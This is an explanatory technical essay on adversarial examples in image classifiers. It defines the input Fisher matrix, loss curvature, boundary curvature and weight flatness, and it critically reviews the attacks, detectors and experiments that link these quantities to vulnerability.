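# Loss curvature and Fisher information as explanations of adversarial vulnerability in neural networks

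## Adversarial examples and the geometric quantities proposed to explain them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns neural networks that classify images, where the change can be too small to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found such examples for every network and image they tried. Random noise caused far fewer errors. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable still left about half correctly classified, while deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large left none. Some examples made for one network also caused errors in networks trained separately.

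Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial vulnerability. Some explanations are geometric and attribute it to how steeply a network's outputs change around an input, or to how sharply some surface bends there. The literature uses the names for these properties (Fisher information, curvature, flatness) in overlapping ways, but the quantities differ, so they need to be defined separately.

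### Classifiers and their derivatives

An image classifier takes a list of numbers $x$, the pixel values, and returns one of $K$ classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $x$ holds 3,072 numbers. From these the network computes $K$ scores, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

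$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. The loss is zero when this probability is 1 and grows without limit as it falls towards 0. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over a set of labelled images.

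The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla \ell(x)$, is a list of slopes, one for each input number, with the weights held fixed. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that number alone increases. The input Jacobian is the corresponding table for the logits, with one row for each class and one column for each input number. Slopes change from place to place, and the input Hessian $H$ records how: it holds a second derivative of the loss for every pair of input numbers. For a small change $r$ to the input,

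$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla \ell(x)^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r.$$

The middle term on the right is the straight-line part of the change, and the last term is the part due to bending.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. An eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. If the input moves a distance of 0.5 along a direction with eigenvalue 4, curvature adds $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times 0.5^2 = 0.5$ to the loss, in addition to the change due to the slope. Many authors summarise a matrix by its largest eigenvalue or by its trace, the sum of all its eigenvalues.

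### Size limits and robust accuracy

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input very near a real one. Researchers usually measure nearness with one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the usual limits for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$; for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 4/255. The two CIFAR-10 limits are far from equivalent, since changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit.

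Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, point out that computing it exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, since a better attack might have found examples that this one missed. An input's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that alters its predicted class. Robust accuracy for changes up to a given size is then the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that lie farther than that from the boundary.

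### Attacks and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived it from their view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, against an earlier suspicion that they are too nonlinear. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel value by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

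$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla \ell(x)).$$

If the loss were exactly linear, no other change within the $\ell_\infty$ limit could raise it more. Goodfellow and his co-authors applied such a step, about the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, to a photograph of a panda. It changed how GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, classified the photograph.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in small moves, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the result back inside the limit whenever it falls outside. On an ordinary network, this repetition makes the attack much stronger. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network at a limit of 4/255. Its accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD.

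PGD can also fail when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks to almost nothing and gives the attack no direction to follow, even though adversarial examples lie close by. This is a form of gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, built AutoAttack partly to deal with it. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one of which uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits; an attack that searches for the smallest successful change; and a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, by more than ten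 percentage points in 13 of them. For one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 66.9% to 26.93%. A geometric explanation that relies on robustness measured with a weak attack may therefore rely on an overestimate.

Adversarial training is the main method of making networks more robust. At each training step an attack perturbs the training images, and the weights then move so as to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a problem with two layers:

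$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\delta$ for the attacker's change and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. With PGD as the inner attack, their CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on unchanged images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Training on one-step FGSM examples is faster, but when the limit on $\delta$ was large it gave no robustness against PGD, because the network learned to handle only the narrow set of examples FGSM produces. Faster variants remain unstable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest fast configuration collapsed in about half its runs until the researchers added a safeguard.

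Robustness has improved slowly since 2017. The best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard, from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, has 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. The model listed below it has 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack alone, but attacks adapted to that model reduced this to 73.10%. Robust models are also less accurate on clean images than ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design, by an average of 7.59 points across the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026). Those 98 models averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy.

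### Four quantities behind the words "curvature" and "flatness"

| Quantity | What one varies | What one holds fixed | What one measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input Fisher matrix | the input | the weights | how far the output probabilities move |
| Input Hessian | the input | the weights and the correct label | how the slope of the loss changes |
| Boundary curvature | the position on the boundary, in input space | the weights and the two classes | how sharply the boundary bends |
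| Weight-space flatness | the weights | the data | how little the loss rises |

In statistics, Fisher information usually describes how sensitive a probability distribution is to a model's parameters, which in a neural network would be the weights. An attacker cannot alter a trained network's weights, so *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018) treats the input as the parameter instead. The resulting matrix, which is computed without the correct label, gives a second-order approximation of the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the network's outputs before and after a small change to the input. A small step along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue changes the output probabilities a lot.

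The input Hessian depends on the label because the loss is computed for the correct class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors call its sorted eigenvalues the curvature profile, and they stress that they take derivatives with respect to inputs, not weights. This curvature does not measure slope. If the loss rises steeply but linearly, the input Hessian is zero, yet a small change to the input may still cause an error.

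Boundary curvature measures how the decision boundary between two classes bends. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define this boundary as the set of inputs at which the two logits are equal. At a point on it, they compute the principal curvatures, which measure the bending in each of a set of perpendicular directions. By their convention, a positive value means that the boundary bows in towards the original image, and a negative value means that it bows away. The boundary does not depend on the network's confidence. Multiplying every logit by ten turns the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 of the earlier example into almost exactly 1, 0 and 0, which changes the input Fisher matrix and the input Hessian but does not move the boundary. Curvature also does not measure distance, since a flat boundary can pass very close to an image.

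Researchers measure weight-space flatness by perturbing the trained weights while keeping the images fixed and recording how much the loss rises, or by computing the trace or largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses a last-layer measure called relative sharpness, which multiplies the trace by the squared norm of the weights. The link to adversarial examples is indirect, because attackers change the input rather than the weights. In a purely linear model, a change to the input has the same effect on the output as some matching change to the weights, so insensitivity to one suggests insensitivity to the other. Deep networks are not linear, so extending this argument to them requires further assumptions about how their earlier layers transform the input.

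### A rise in loss and a change of class

Several of the results about these quantities bound how much the loss can rise, rather than address whether the predicted class changes. Walter and colleagues distinguish their loss-based definition of robustness from the usual one. Theirs calls a model robust at an input if no change within a radius $\delta$ raises the loss by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The usual definition requires only that the prediction stay the same.

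Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. Its prediction is right, with a loss of 0.92. If it instead gives the correct class 0.45 and a single other class 0.55, its prediction is wrong, but the loss is lower, at 0.80. The prediction is always right when the loss is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, because the correct class then has more than half the probability, and always wrong when the loss is above $\log 10$, about 2.30, because the correct class then has less than a tenth. Between these values, it can be either. A theorem that limits the rise in loss therefore guarantees a correct prediction only if it keeps the total loss below $\log 2$.

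### Three tests of an explanation

A geometric quantity might explain vulnerability in more than one sense, and evidence for one sense may not support another. The most modest claim is that, within a single trained network, inputs with a high value of the quantity need the smallest changes to be misclassified. Zhao and colleagues tested this claim for the eigenvalues of the input Fisher matrix, using a binary search to find the smallest change that caused a misclassification. A positive result makes the quantity useful for flagging fragile inputs, but it does not establish a cause, because a third factor, such as the network's confidence, may influence both the eigenvalue and the distance to the decision boundary.

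Comparing networks is a stricter test. A quantity that explains why some networks are fragile and others are not should rank them correctly, preferably across different architectures and training methods. Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the training method affected boundary distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did. Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. This fits the idea that curvature explains vulnerability, but adversarial training changes many things about a network at once, so the flattening could be a side effect.

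The strictest test of an explanation is to change the proposed quantity directly and see whether robustness follows. To learn whether low curvature was the main effect of adversarial training or a by-product, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the input Hessian instead of adversarial examples. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, took a similar approach with the trace of the input Fisher matrix. Such penalties rarely change only the intended quantity. A penalty that shrinks gradients can stop an attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist, so the result depends on the strength of the attack used to test the trained network.

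The same test works in reverse, when an intervention changes the quantity but cannot change robustness. Walter and colleagues multiplied the last-layer weights of trained networks by factors from 0.25 to 50, which makes the loss sharper or flatter without retraining. If the last layer has no bias terms, this scales all the logits equally, so each input keeps the same predicted class and the same distance to the decision boundary.

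## How Fisher information measures sensitivity to input changes

Zhao and colleagues claim that the eigenvector of the input Fisher matrix with the largest eigenvalue is the most damaging direction for a small change to the image, and that the eigenvalue measures how vulnerable the network is in that direction. The claim relies on a second-order expansion, which is accurate for very small changes but can be quite inaccurate at the distance where a prediction flips.

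### From a divergence to a matrix

With the weights fixed, each input $x$ determines a probability $p_i(x)$ for each of the $K$ classes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs before and after a change $r$ is

$$D(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x+r)}.$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, write out the expansion in full. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of $\log p_i$ with respect to the input and $H_i$ its matrix of second derivatives. Replacing each $\log p_i(x+r)$ by its second-order approximation gives

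$$D(r) \approx -\Big(\sum_i p_i g_i\Big)^{\!\top} r \;-\; \tfrac12\, r^\top \Big(\sum_i p_i H_i\Big) r.$$

The first sum is zero. Each $p_i g_i$ equals the gradient of $p_i$ itself, and the probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients cancel. In the second sum, $p_i H_i$ equals the second derivative of $p_i$ minus $p_i g_i g_i^\top$, and the second derivatives of the probabilities cancel for the same reason. What remains is

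$$D(r) \approx \tfrac12\, r^\top F r, \qquad F = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\, g_i g_i^\top,$$

where $F$ is the input Fisher matrix.

The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular, so any change $r$ splits into components along them, and each component adds half its eigenvalue times its squared length to the divergence. For a fixed $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$, the divergence is largest when $r$ lies entirely along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this maximum as $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$.

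An eigenvector doesn't determine the sign of the perturbation, since $r$ and $-r$ give the same quadratic value. Zhao and colleagues keep whichever sign raises the loss. *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (2019) instead computes the true divergence for both signs and keeps the sign with the larger value. The argument is also specific to the $\ell_2$ norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the permitted changes form a cube, and the quadratic form is largest at a corner that the top eigenvector does not generally identify. Wei and colleagues move every pixel by the full limit according to the sign of its entry in the eigenvector, as FGSM does with the gradient. This reaches a corner, but not necessarily the one where the quadratic form is largest.

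Researchers had used the same eigenvector for other purposes before Zhao and colleagues. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) trains networks to keep their outputs steady when the input moves along it. Because $D$ does not involve the correct class, the method also works on images without labels. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) refined it and tested it more widely in *Virtual Adversarial Training*. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (2017) applies the idea to models of human vision, using the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues to predict the most and least visible distortions of an image.

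### The softmax formula and its rank

For a network that ends in a softmax, $g_i$ is the gradient of logit $z_i$ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Inserting this into the definition gives

$$F = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $J$ is the input Jacobian, $p$ is the list of class probabilities and $\operatorname{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product $Jr$ is the list of logit changes that a small step $r$ causes, and $r^\top F r$ is the variance of that list under the network's own probabilities. Take the earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A step that raises only the second logit by 1 has a variance of about 0.18, and hence an approximate divergence of 0.09. A step that raises all three logits by 1 has zero variance, and indeed leaves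 every probability unchanged.

Because of this second case, the rank of $F$, its number of non-zero eigenvalues, is less than the number of classes, $K$. The middle matrix has $K$ rows and columns and maps the all-equal change to zero, so its rank, and therefore the rank of $F$, is at most $K-1$. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) prove this bound in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, where they call $F$ the local data matrix. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values and ten classes, at most nine eigenvalues are non-zero. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 input values and 1,000 classes, the bound is 999.

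The low rank explains why random noise does so little harm compared with deliberate changes. A random change of fixed length has, on average, an equal share of its squared length in each input direction, so on CIFAR-10 the average divergence it causes is, to second order, at most 9/3,072 of the worst case, or about 0.3%. This bound applies to any ten-class softmax network, however robust, so it explains why noise does less harm than an attack but not why a tiny attack can fool some networks.

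That depends on the size of the eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues bound the largest one by

$$\lambda_{\max} \le 2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\lVert J\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert J\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches an input step. (The version in the main text of their paper lacks the factor 2, which their appendix includes and which a two-class model needs.) The bound separates two influences, the steepness of the logits and the network's uncertainty. If one class has nearly all the probability, the eigenvalue can be small even when the logits are steep. Zhang and colleagues take a small value as the sign of a stable region, although multiplying all the logits by a constant changes the eigenvalue without moving the decision boundary.

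### Finding the top eigenvector without building the matrix

For that ImageNet photograph, $F$ would have about 23 billion entries. Power iteration avoids storing them. It starts from a random vector $v$ of length 1, multiplies it by $F$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Every multiplication stretches the component along the top eigenvector more than the others, so $v$ gradually turns towards it. The turning is slow when the second eigenvalue is close to the first. Each multiplication needs only the class gradients:

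$$Fv = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\,(g_i^\top v)\,g_i.$$

Zhao and colleagues report that a full eigendecomposition took 1.49 seconds on CIFAR-10, while power iteration took 0.28 seconds. On ImageNet, the full decomposition was infeasible and power iteration took about 48 seconds. They cut this to about 3 seconds by making about 200 random draws from the classes, weighted by their probabilities, instead of summing over all 1,000.

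Another shortcut uses the gradient of $D$, which is zero at $r=0$ and close to $\xi Fv$ at a very small step $\xi v$. A single backward pass through the network therefore approximates this product without separate gradients for each class. Miyato and colleagues use this approximation to keep their method's computation within three times that of ordinary training. Wei and colleagues use the low rank of $F$ instead. They form a $K$-by-$K$ matrix from the dot products of the class gradients, weighted by the square roots of the probabilities. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $F$, and one more multiplication converts its top eigenvector into that of $F$. For CIFAR-10, they decompose a matrix with 10 rows instead of 3,072.

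### The link to the curvature of the loss

Although the input Hessian depends on the correct class $y$ and $F$ does not, differentiating the cross-entropy loss twice produces $F$ plus a second term:

$$H = F + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]\big)\,\nabla^2 z_k.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\nabla^2 z_k$ is the matrix of second derivatives of logit $k$. Only the second term depends on the label, and it is zero if the logits are locally linear in the input.

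In many image networks, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input equals the Fisher information at almost every input. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a network built from ReLU units and linear layers divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. The second derivatives of the logits are therefore zero everywhere except on the borders between regions, which have zero volume. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) derives a closed formula for the input Hessian of such networks, $J^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$, which is also the Fisher information. Since pointwise loss curvature and Fisher information are the same matrix in a ReLU network, they are not rival explanations of vulnerability, and a correlation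 between robustness and one of them is also a correlation with the other.

At these points, the Hessian therefore does not depend on the correct label, has rank below $K$, and has no negative eigenvalues. The curvature comes entirely from the softmax and the loss because the logits are locally linear. One can compute the Hessian from the logits' first derivatives and the predicted probabilities alone, so it measures how steeply the logits change, weighted by the model's uncertainty, as much as it measures how the loss bends.

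The identity applies to curvature at a point, not over a distance. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps at each border between regions, and a Hessian computed inside a region does not include those jumps. An estimate that compares gradients at two points includes any jumps between them, so it can differ from the Fisher matrix. In networks with smooth activation functions, the second term is also non-zero, so the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, unlike $F$.

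Singla and colleagues also asked when the top eigenvector differs from the gradient of the loss. They assumed a prediction close to certain, with the remaining probability spread evenly over many classes, and proved that the Hessian then approaches

$$H \approx \frac{\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top}{1-p_y}.$$

This matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is parallel to the gradient. In their proof, the approximation drops a part of $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ that is about 3% of the size of the part it keeps when there are 1,000 classes, but about 28% when there are ten. To test the consequence, they used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, to map which pixels mattered most in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with and without the Hessian. The maps were similar for confident predictions but could differ substantially for uncertain ones. So when there are many classes and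 the network classifies an image confidently, an attack along the top Fisher eigenvector should differ little from a single step along the gradient.

### A two-class example

A linear model with two classes is simple enough to compare the quadratic formula with the exact answer. Let $z = w^\top x + b$ be the difference between the two logits, so that the first class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Fisher matrix is

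$$F = p(1-p)\,ww^\top.$$

*Concept frustration* (2026) proves the same form for a two-class network with one hidden layer. The network's inputs are internal activations, and the derivatives are taken with respect to them. The only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is $w$, which is perpendicular to the decision boundary.

Suppose $w$ has length 2 and $z = 2$ at the input. Then $p$ is about 0.88, and the top eigenvalue is $0.88 \times 0.12 \times 4$, or about 0.42. The boundary, where $z = 0$, is at a distance of $2/2 = 1$ from the input.

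| Length of the step | Quadratic formula | True divergence, towards the boundary | True divergence, away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.067 | 0.041 |
| 1 (distance to the boundary) | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.52 | 0.35 |

For a step of 0.1 towards the boundary, the formula is about 5% too low. At the boundary itself, it is more than a third too low, giving 0.21 instead of 0.33. The error comes from the factor $p(1-p)$, which grows as the prediction becomes less certain and raises the top eigenvalue from 0.42 at the starting point to 1 at the boundary. Nonlinearity in the network cannot be responsible, because the logit is exactly linear here.

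In this model, the eigenvalue is larger at inputs nearer the boundary. At an input where $z = 4$, the distance is 2 and the eigenvalue is only 0.07. But the eigenvalue is not a distance, and a large divergence does not necessarily mean that the prediction has changed. A step of length 1 away from the boundary produces a divergence of 0.13 while making the model more certain of the class it already predicted. Wei and colleagues criticise ordinary adversarial training for producing "pseudo-attacks", which raise the loss without changing the predicted class. Their own method maximises the approximate divergence, which can also grow without a change of class.

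The approximation's error is harder to determine in real networks. Zhang and colleagues bound it by a constant times $n^{3/2}\lVert r\rVert^3$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image and a change of length 0.5, the bound is about 3,500 times the largest third derivative of the divergence, which is too loose to be useful in practice. They also measured the error on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at a limit of 8/255, found that it was less than 0.1% of the top eigenvalue, and concluded that it can be ignored. But the error should be compared with the quadratic term, because that is the term it corrects. In the two-class example, the error for a step of 0.1 is about 0.03% of the eigenvalue but 5% of the quadratic term.

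### Following the metric as it changes

Several authors describe the same matrix using Riemannian geometry, which studies spaces where the length of a small step depends on where one takes it. For probability distributions, the Fisher metric gives a small change $dp$ the squared length $\sum_i (dp_i)^2/p_i$, so a shift of 0.01 adds more to the length in a class with probability 0.02 than in one with probability 0.5. A network maps inputs to distributions, so one can measure an input step by the length of the output step it causes, which mathematicians call pulling the metric back from output to input. The squared length of a small input step $r$ is then $r^\top F r$, and the top eigenvector of $F$ is the direction in which a step of given pixel size is longest under the pulled-back metric.

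$F$ is a degenerate metric because most input steps have length zero under it. *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that it therefore cannot serve as a proper metric on the whole input space. Grementieri and Fioresi restrict it to the directions with non-zero eigenvalues and prove that in a ReLU network, where the rank of $F$ stays constant, these directions fit together into low-dimensional sheets. In a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they found that paths along one sheet could connect images of different digits. Moving at right angles to the sheet soon produced images that looked like meaningless noise to a human, but the network still classified them with high confidence.

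Under the geometric reading, the natural quantity to maximise is the distance accumulated along a path, with the metric updated on the way, rather than $r^\top F r$ at the starting point. In the two-class example, the distance to the boundary is 0.65 under the starting metric, but 0.87 when we add up the lengths of small steps and update the metric at each one. The distance is also symmetric, unlike the KL divergence. Between the starting point and the boundary, the divergence is 0.33 in one order and 0.43 in the other.

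Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022), in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*, use this idea to build an attack. An exact search for the farthest point within a given $\ell_2$ limit would require solving a differential equation for every candidate, so they approximate the path by two straight steps. The attack moves along the top eigenvector for part of the permitted length, recomputes $F$ at the new point, and uses the remaining length to move along the new top eigenvector. They also derive a formula that predicts $F$ at the new point from $F$ at the starting point using the Riemann curvature tensor, which describes how a metric departs from that of flat space.

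Recomputing helps only if the top eigenvector changes direction. In the two-class linear model it never does, so the second step continues in the same direction as the first. Tron and colleagues therefore tested a small network with smooth activations on the exclusive-or problem, in which the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They attacked 5,000 random points and used 60% of the permitted length for the first step. At best, the two-step attack's success rate was about half a percentage point higher than the one-step attack's over the whole input square, and almost one point higher near its centre, where the curvature is greatest. On MNIST the advantage was negligible for small length limits, clearest for intermediate ones, and unreliable for large ones, where both approximations become inaccurate.

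Tron and colleagues conclude that curvature plays an important role in robustness. Their results fit that view, but they compared their method only with the one-step Fisher attack. Any attack that recomputes its direction after moving has an advantage over one that does not, as the earlier results for FGSM and PGD showed, and PGD gains this advantage without using Riemannian geometry. In the exclusive-or experiment, they also recomputed $F$ directly instead of using the curvature formula. Separating the effect of the metric from that of the extra step would require a comparison with a two-step gradient attack of the same total length.

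None of this explains why the top eigenvalue should be large. *Vulnerability of Deep Learning* (Kenway, 2018) offers a possible reason based on the renormalisation group, which physicists use to study how a system's description changes from small scales to large ones. Kenway models a network as a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of layer trained one at a time, and assumes that with enough layers the output settles at a fixed point for each class. If a fixed point has an unstable direction, each layer multiplies a small disturbance along it by a factor greater than 1, so the disturbance grows exponentially with depth. The Fisher matrix of the output contains the product of these factors, so its top eigenvector identifies the dangerous change to the input. Without such a direction, only images that are also ambiguous to people would be at risk. Kenway proposes a way to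 test trained networks for unstable directions but reports no experiments. The argument would also need further work to cover current networks, whose layers are of a different kind and are trained together.

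## Tests of Fisher information as a predictor of vulnerability

If the top eigenvalue of the input Fisher matrix measures vulnerability, a network should be easiest to fool on the images where that eigenvalue is largest. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 800 random images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image they computed the top eigenvalue and searched along its eigenvector, up to an $\ell_2$ length of 6, for the shortest step that changed the prediction. The length of this step fell roughly linearly as the logarithm of the eigenvalue rose.

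### How much the eigenvalue adds to the margin and the gradient

A very simple model already predicts that straight line. Let $m$ be the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. When the network is confident and a single rival class holds nearly all the remaining probability,

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx e^{-m}\,\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2, \qquad \text{distance to the boundary} \approx \frac{m}{\lVert\nabla m\rVert}.$$

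Zhang and colleagues derive a similar form for the eigenvalue in an appendix. The eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ and the distance to the boundary both depend on the margin and on how steeply it changes. If the steepness is about the same for every image, the distance falls linearly as $\log \lambda_{\max}$ rises. In the earlier two-class example, where the steepness is 2 everywhere, inputs at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the boundary have eigenvalues of about 0.42, 0.07 and 0.01.

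All the variation in that example comes from the margin, which you can calculate from the logits without computing a derivative. The results on the 800 images support the claim that the eigenvalue predicts fragility within a network. But Zhao and colleagues didn't test the margin or the ratio $m/\lVert\nabla m\rVert$, which estimates the distance directly, so the results don't establish that the eigenvalue is a better predictor than either.

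They did compare the eigenvector and the gradient as directions for a single-step attack. On MNIST, the shortest successful step averaged 1.80 along the eigenvector and 2.11 along the gradient, so the eigenvector step was 15% shorter. It was 5% shorter on CIFAR-10 (1.06 against 1.11) and 2% shorter on ImageNet (0.47 against 0.48). The small difference on ImageNet is expected from Singla and colleagues' result that the two directions nearly coincide when there are many classes and the network is confident. That result doesn't explain why the percentage difference was three times as large on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes.

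Zhao and colleagues conclude that eigenvectors characterise robustness better than gradients do. The advantage is small, and repeating the gradient step strengthens the attack far more, as the earlier comparison of FGSM with PGD showed.

On MNIST, an eigenvector step of length 2.0 also fooled two networks on every image, even though both had undergone adversarial training with single gradient steps. There is no matching figure for a gradient step, so the training may have missed the eigenvector direction in particular, or it may have been weak overall.

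### Detecting adversarial inputs

The eigenvalues may help detect adversarial inputs even if they add little to an attack. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest to separate adversarial images from clean and randomly noised ones, using the 20 largest eigenvalues at each image as features. On a ten-class dataset, the input Fisher matrix has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so at least 11 of the 20 features were zero apart from rounding error.

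They scored the detector by AUC, the chance that it rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Across five attacks, the AUC was between 93% and 99% on MNIST and between 80% and 99% on CIFAR-10. The detector beat a combination of two earlier detection scores in nine of the ten comparisons. On MNIST it also worked on attacks that were not in its training data, with AUCs from 89% to 99%.

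The two-class example suggests how an attacker might evade such a detector. The eigenvalue peaks at the boundary, so an input that has only just crossed it is easy to detect. If the attacker keeps moving the input until it is as far from the boundary as it was at the start, the eigenvalue returns to its original value, but the prediction is now wrong. Zhao and colleagues mention that Carlini and Wagner had bypassed earlier detectors by changing the attack's objective, but they did not test their own detector against an attacker trying to evade it.

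Martin and Elster (2019), in *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, built detectors from a different matrix, the Fisher matrix of the weights, which measures how far the output probabilities for a given image would move if the trained weights changed. Even a small network has around a million weights, so they avoided the full matrix and computed either its trace or its value along the direction in which one training step would move the weights. They attacked an MNIST network with ten gradient steps at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1, which cut its accuracy from 98.5% to 52.5%. The trace detected the attacked images with an AUC of 94%, and two versions of the directional measure reached 92% and 93%. They counted failed attacks as adversarial, which makes detection harder.

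The two matrices may work about equally well because both contain the factor $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, which generally grows as the network becomes less certain. They differ only in the derivatives on either side of it. A detector given only the predicted probabilities would therefore have been a useful comparison. Zhao and colleagues' results offer some evidence that uncertainty is not the full explanation. One of the earlier scores they tested was a Bayesian estimate of the network's uncertainty, and its AUC on MNIST ranged from 25% to 92% over the same five attacks, well below that of the eigenvalues.

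### Comparing networks by their mean eigenvalue

Zhang and colleagues use the eigenvalue to compare whole networks. They average it over 500 images and propose the average as a measure of robustness that doesn't depend on a particular attack. They report that it correlates strongly with adversarial vulnerability, but their tables give that claim only limited support.

Their first test compares a ResNet18 before and after adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for a small $\ell_2$ change that makes a wrong class outscore the right one. The mean eigenvalue fell by 66%, from 2.38 to 0.82. The success rate of the CW attack, measured on images that the network had classified correctly, fell by almost the same proportion, from 93.64% to 29.60%. But after the training, 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 still succeeded on 86.67% of such images.

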